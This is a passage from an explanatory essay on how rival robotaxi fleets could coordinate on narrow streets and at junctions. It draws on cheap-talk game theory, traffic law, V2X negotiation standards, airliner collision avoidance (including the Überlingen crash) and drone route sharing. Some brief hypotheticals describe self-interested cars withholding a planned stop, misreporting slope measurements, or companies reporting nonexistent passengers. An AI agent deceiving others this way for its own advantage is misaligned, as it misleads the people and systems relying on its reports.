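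That isn't true of every game with a good shared outcome. Suppose the two cars that can save 10 minutes each by sharing a ferry can also save one minute by driving if the other stays off the road. A would still rather share the ferry than drive, so "I will take the ferry" is self-committing. But if A has decided to drive, it also benefits if B believes the message, because B would then leave the road clear. Robert Aumann concluded from a similar example that B should ignore such a message. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

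Communication helps least in the case of the two companies choosing between courteous and assertive fleets. A promise to be courteous is not self-committing, because each company saves time by being assertive whatever its rival does.

### What five seconds do to a conversation

On the narrow street, the problem is instead that both cars may send messages at once. If both announce "I will go", each message is credible by itself, but together they don't settle which car goes first. Farrell and Rabin call the result a "sidewalk shuffle". They expect it to disappear when the parties have identical goals and can talk for long enough, but warn that when interests differ, haggling can use up much of what the parties stood to gain.

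Suppose two cars each announce either "I will go" or "you go" every tenth of a second, and try again if both say the same thing. To minimise their total delay, they should choose at random with even odds. On average, they fail once before they succeed, and each car loses about 2.6 seconds, of which only 0.1 comes from talking.

If each car counts only its own delay, it has a reason to insist on going first. In the equilibrium where both cars behave alike, each does so about 98 per cent of the time. They need about 26 rounds to settle the order, and each loses an average of 5 seconds, as much as if it had given way at once. That is still much better than a standoff, but a rule that made each car wait half the time would reduce the average loss to 2.5 seconds. Farrell and Rabin accept that a rigid convention may work better than talk in such cases, although they generally prefer talk because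 people can fit it to the situation.

A private stake also affects what the cars reveal. In the example of the passenger who wants to get out halfway along the street, a car that counts everyone's delay would announce the stop and let the other car go first. If it counted only its own delay, it would not announce the stop, which would save it 5 seconds and delay the other car by 65.

Drawing random numbers by radio has a similar weakness, because a car could claim a high number to win. Farrell and Rabin mention a method that avoids this, in which both parties say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. One party wins if the words match, and the other wins if they differ. As long as one car chooses at random, the other can't improve its chances. The cars must first agree which of them wins on a match, perhaps the one heading further north, and neither may hear the other's word before choosing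 its own.

### Words, time and trust

Even an honest message is useless to a listener that doesn't know what it means. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring all talk is always an equilibrium, because if nobody listens, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. They find this absurd for people who share a language. Without a shared language, even "yes" can mislead. Their example is the Greek word for "yes", "ne", which an English speaker could mistake for "no". Rival companies' cars share no language until their engineers agree on a message format and on what a car commits to when it sends "wait".

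Vehicles also have little time to communicate. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 30 kilometres per hour, get about 8 metres closer every half second. Qi and colleagues, whose opinion-guided strategy needs no messages, add that communication is vulnerable to delay and ambiguous protocols, particularly between agents of different kinds.

The receiver must be able to trust the sender. On the narrow street, a car should go only if the chance that the other will go too is below about one in 33,000. If messages are forged, faulty or out of date more often than that, a car that receives "I will wait" must also see the other car stop before going. A digital signature can show that a certified device sent the message, but it does not prove that the driving software will do as announced.

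### What traffic law settles

Traffic law can assign roles without any communication between vehicles. Under the California Vehicle Code, when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for both, the one going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up to a place where they can pass. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to traffic coming uphill whenever they can. Both match the slope rule that lets the two taxis pass each other.

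The California rule doesn't cover a flat street. Under another Highway Code rule, drivers give way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked cars on their own side. This works well when all the parked cars are on one side. When cars are parked on both sides, as in the standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab in Austin, every vehicle following the rule would wait.

The rules for a four-way stop have similar gaps. In California, a vehicle must yield to one that has already entered the junction. If two enter from different roads at the same time, the one on the left yields to the one on its right. When four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so all of them must yield and the rule doesn't determine who goes first. Two cars may also disagree about whether they arrived at the same time, since each relies on its own sensors.

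Right-of-way rules mostly specify who must yield. They rarely require the driver with priority to go, so a car that has priority but isn't sure the other car will yield can lawfully wait. Qi and colleagues also point out that fixed priorities fail when the other agent doesn't follow them.

Cars may also fail to act on a rule that everyone knows, as a power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025. California drivers must stop at a dark traffic light and then proceed when it is safe, as at a stop sign. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo had trained its cars to ask remote staff for guidance at a broken light, and when a whole section of the city lost power, the requests overwhelmed the staff. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said the lesson was that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer.

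Photographs of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars before others. That is hard for an operator whose system treats each car as independent. The rule for dark traffic lights determines who crosses next, but it doesn't help once cars are blocking each other's way out.

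### Cars that negotiate by radio

Engineers have been developing messages for cases that traffic rules leave open. V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything", covers radio communication between vehicles and with equipment such as traffic lights. The basic messages report a vehicle's position and speed. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, a standard first published in 2023, also allows vehicles to share and coordinate planned manoeuvres.

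*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation based on the principles of SAE and its European counterpart, ETSI. A car uses it to change lanes as follows.

1. All cars regularly broadcast the path they intend to follow over the next few seconds.
2. The car that wants to change lanes sends a request to a car in the other lane every tenth of a second.
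3. The second car accepts, or declines by carrying on and sending some other message. If no acceptance arrives within half a second, the attempt ends.
4. After an acceptance, the first car sends confirmations and the second sends status reports, again ten times a second, until the manoeuvre is finished or time runs out.

In the simulations, the second car makes room by braking gently for one second. After five seconds it is about nine metres behind where it would have been, a delay of roughly a quarter of a second at 120 kilometres per hour. The simulated cars refuse requests because they are busy with another manoeuvre, never to avoid this delay, so the results don't show how often a rival's car would agree.

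Coordinated lane changes succeed much more often when vehicles broadcast their intended paths. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, compared this with assuming that nearby vehicles would keep their current speed. On a simulated motorway, sharing paths raised the success rate from 57 to 85 per cent in light traffic and from 41 to 79 per cent in denser traffic. These figures are close to a best case, because the researchers gave each car nearly exact knowledge of the paths of vehicles up to 500 metres ahead. SAE's standard makes this kind of sharing optional.

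The standards also leave each car to decide which other car to ask for room. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues (2026) found that if the nearest car behind in the next lane couldn't make room, the one after it often could. Between 20 and 30 per cent of the coordinations involved that second car.

A car that has sent a request treats anything other than an acceptance as a refusal. If both taxis on the narrow street asked to go first at the same moment, each would seemingly take the other's request for a refusal and give up. They would need a tie-breaking rule, or at least different delays before asking again.

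Tests with real vehicles are at an early stage. In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026) report that a prototype on a proving ground successfully negotiated with a car that was trying to cut in. The prototype received the other car's intention, slowed down and opened a gap. Their January 2026 paper describes the ETSI standard they used as still in progress.

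### Whether robotaxi companies use it

Few cars on the road have the radios needed to communicate with other vehicles. American carmakers long had two incompatible systems to choose from, and GAO (2022), the US Congress's audit agency, reported that few had produced vehicles equipped to exchange safety messages with either. In 2020 the FCC, which regulates radio in the United States, kept 30 megahertz of spectrum for transport and decided that users must move to the newer system, C-V2X, but it did not require anyone to install that system.

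The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, later described American deployment as "currently stalled". The government's 2024 plan to revive it set modest goals for cars. One was for two carmakers to commit to building equipped vehicles by the 2028 model year, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

Robotaxis don't depend on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. Companies can deploy automated vehicles without it, according to a filing published by the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. There is no public sign that Waymo, Tesla and Zoox cars negotiate with one another by radio.

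The closest evidence of the companies' attitude comes from Haas Alert, whose simpler service warns drivers about approaching emergency vehicles over ordinary mobile networks. Its chief strategy officer told Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) in July that it was talking to all the major self-driving companies but had no pilot programme to announce. He said the companies were reluctant to rely on cloud services and preferred sensors built into the car. He has a product to sell, but the preference is understandable, since a robotaxi must cope with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who send no messages.

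Mobile networks may still be the easier way for vehicles to communicate, because robotaxis already use them to reach remote staff. SAE International's *Analysis of Network V2X-Based Services and Opportunities for Standardization* (February 2026) examined how to run V2X services over these networks. It was meant to support future standards, so a finished standard for rival fleets is probably still some time away.

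### How two airliners avoid choosing the same direction

Airlines also compete, but for decades their aircraft have shared a system to avoid collisions. The US Congress required airliners to carry TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, after a 1986 mid-air collision over Cerritos, California. Like the taxis, two aircraft on a collision course need to do different things, one climbing and the other descending. TCAS assigns those roles in five steps.

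1. About once a second, each aircraft's unit sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. The time the reply takes gives the distance, and the reply itself contains the altitude.
2. From the change in distance, the unit estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest. Between about 20 and 48 seconds beforehand, depending on altitude, it alerts the crew.
3. If the danger persists, then between about 15 and 35 seconds beforehand the unit chooses the direction, up or down, that should leave enough room.
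4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft's unit, which then chooses the opposite direction.
5. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one in the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The address is a number that identifies each aircraft's transponder.

Two simultaneous requests on the narrow street could be resolved by comparing the two units' addresses. The addresses have nothing to do with the encounter, but the method still works because both units can compare the same two numbers and get the same answer, without drawing lots or judging who is nearer.

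The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS meets nearly all the conditions that make a message useful. Every unit uses the same channel and vocabulary, and the exchange takes very little time. The airlines have almost no stake in which aircraft climbs, so that choice is much closer to a game of pure coordination than a dispute over which car goes first on a street.

### The Überlingen collision

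On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had told them to, and he repeated his instruction because he didn't know what TCAS had advised. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

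The two devices had coordinated correctly. Each crew also followed a sensible rule, and either rule would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it.

| | Tupolev obeys the device and climbs | Tupolev obeys the controller and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing obeys the device and descends | Tupolev passes above | Both descend and collide |
| Boeing obeys the controller and stays level | Tupolev passes above | Tupolev passes below |

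Everyone involved wanted the same thing, so this was miscoordination in the strict sense. It arose in the choice of which instruction to follow, which in turn determined whether to climb or descend. German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' procedures on this point were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was also working alone at two stations, with some of his equipment down for maintenance.

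Sharing an employer would not have protected the crews. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had almost collided when both crews descended, one following a controller's instruction and the other following a TCAS instruction.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. A newer version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply.

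A robotaxi may have to follow traffic law, a radio agreement with another car, a police officer's gestures and advice from remote staff all at once. If two companies rank these sources differently, their cars could each behave well and still collide or get stuck. A convention between fleets therefore has to include an order of priority among the sources.

### Drones that share their plans

Delivery drones coordinate before they take off. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised two competitors, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace around Dallas while keeping their drones apart by sharing planned routes. Under the industry standard for such systems, an operator describes each flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. The operator's software checks these blocks against the flights others have already planned. If two flights of equal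 priority overlap, the one planned later generally has to change.

"Whoever planned first has priority" is a clear rule that needs no negotiation. But it gives each company a reason to file plans early and reserve more airspace than it needs, so it works best while the sky is fairly empty. Robotaxis would find it harder to reserve a narrow street, because traffic and pedestrians make their arrival times unpredictable and most other cars would not take part.

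### Agreement before deployment

TCAS and the drone system both work because the parties settled the important questions before any two aircraft met. Rival taxi companies could do the same, but they would need to agree on more than a goal.

Suppose both companies agree that their cars should minimise total delay, and each trains its own fleet. One fleet learns that the uphill car goes first, and the other learns that the downhill car does. Cars from the same fleet coordinate correctly, but when cars from different fleets meet on a slope, either both go or both wait. Both companies kept their agreement, but the shared goal has two equally good equilibria, and they trained their fleets for different ones.

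For cases that anyone can foresee, companies able to agree on a goal could also agree on the rule, or deploy the same driving software. Adding "uphill first" to the agreement would take one sentence. Even without agreeing on a rule, one company's cars could adapt if the company knew the other's rule.

Sharing a single system is less attractive because the companies compete largely on how well their software drives. A fault in that system could also stop every robotaxi in a city at once.

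Still, no one can list every situation in advance. Companies can deal with this by agreeing on a procedure. The designers of TCAS, for example, specified how two units exchange choices and which one gives way in a tie, rather than cataloguing encounters between aircraft. The written principles that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models were a similar but much looser agreement.

Cars from companies that share a rule may still disagree about the facts. On a street that is almost flat, two cars facing each other may each detect a slight rise ahead, so both conclude that they are going uphill. They could exchange measurements and use the average, but a car that counted only its own delay would have a reason to misreport its measurement. Reading the slope from the same published map would be safer, since the cars would then agree on which one is going uphill even if the map were wrong.

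### Who sets the convention, and who pays for it

An established convention can survive even if it is unfair. Suppose cars from companies A and B meet on narrow streets 10,000 times a day and the rule always makes B's car wait. B loses nearly 14 hours of driving time a day and A loses none. B still does best to comply, because a standoff would be worse for it than waiting. Under the slope rule, each company would lose about 7 hours a day if their cars were equally likely to be going uphill.

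Real rules are unlikely to name a company, but a neutral rule can still favour one. Suppose a car carrying a passenger goes before an empty one, and ties are split evenly between companies A and B. If 44 per cent of A's cars are empty and 20 per cent of B's are, A's car waits in 62 per cent of meetings between the two companies' cars. The rule may still be a good one, since an empty car loses little by waiting, but it would also give both companies a reason to report passengers who weren't there.

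Legislators have the best claim to set such rules, because human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians have to live with them too. Axios reported in July 2026 that the U.S. Congress had yet to pass a law on self-driving cars, leaving states and cities to write their own rules. A bill in New Jersey would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, and a state could require a radio in the same way. But if every state wrote a different radio rule, they would recreate the problem of incompatible conventions.

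Standards bodies have more technical expertise, but much of it comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Toyota researchers, for instance, co-wrote both lane-change studies by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues. Company involvement is reasonable because standards need people who understand the cars, but a firm that takes no part may find that the standard suits its rivals' vehicles better than its own.

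If nobody deliberately sets a rule, the largest fleet's behavior may become the rule. A newcomer whose cars meet one company's robotaxis in nine out of ten encounters has a strong reason to adapt to how those cars already behave. If they usually press ahead, the newcomer's cars will learn to wait, which will delay its passengers. An "odd or even" draw would divide the waiting equally, but the larger company would have to agree to give up its advantage.
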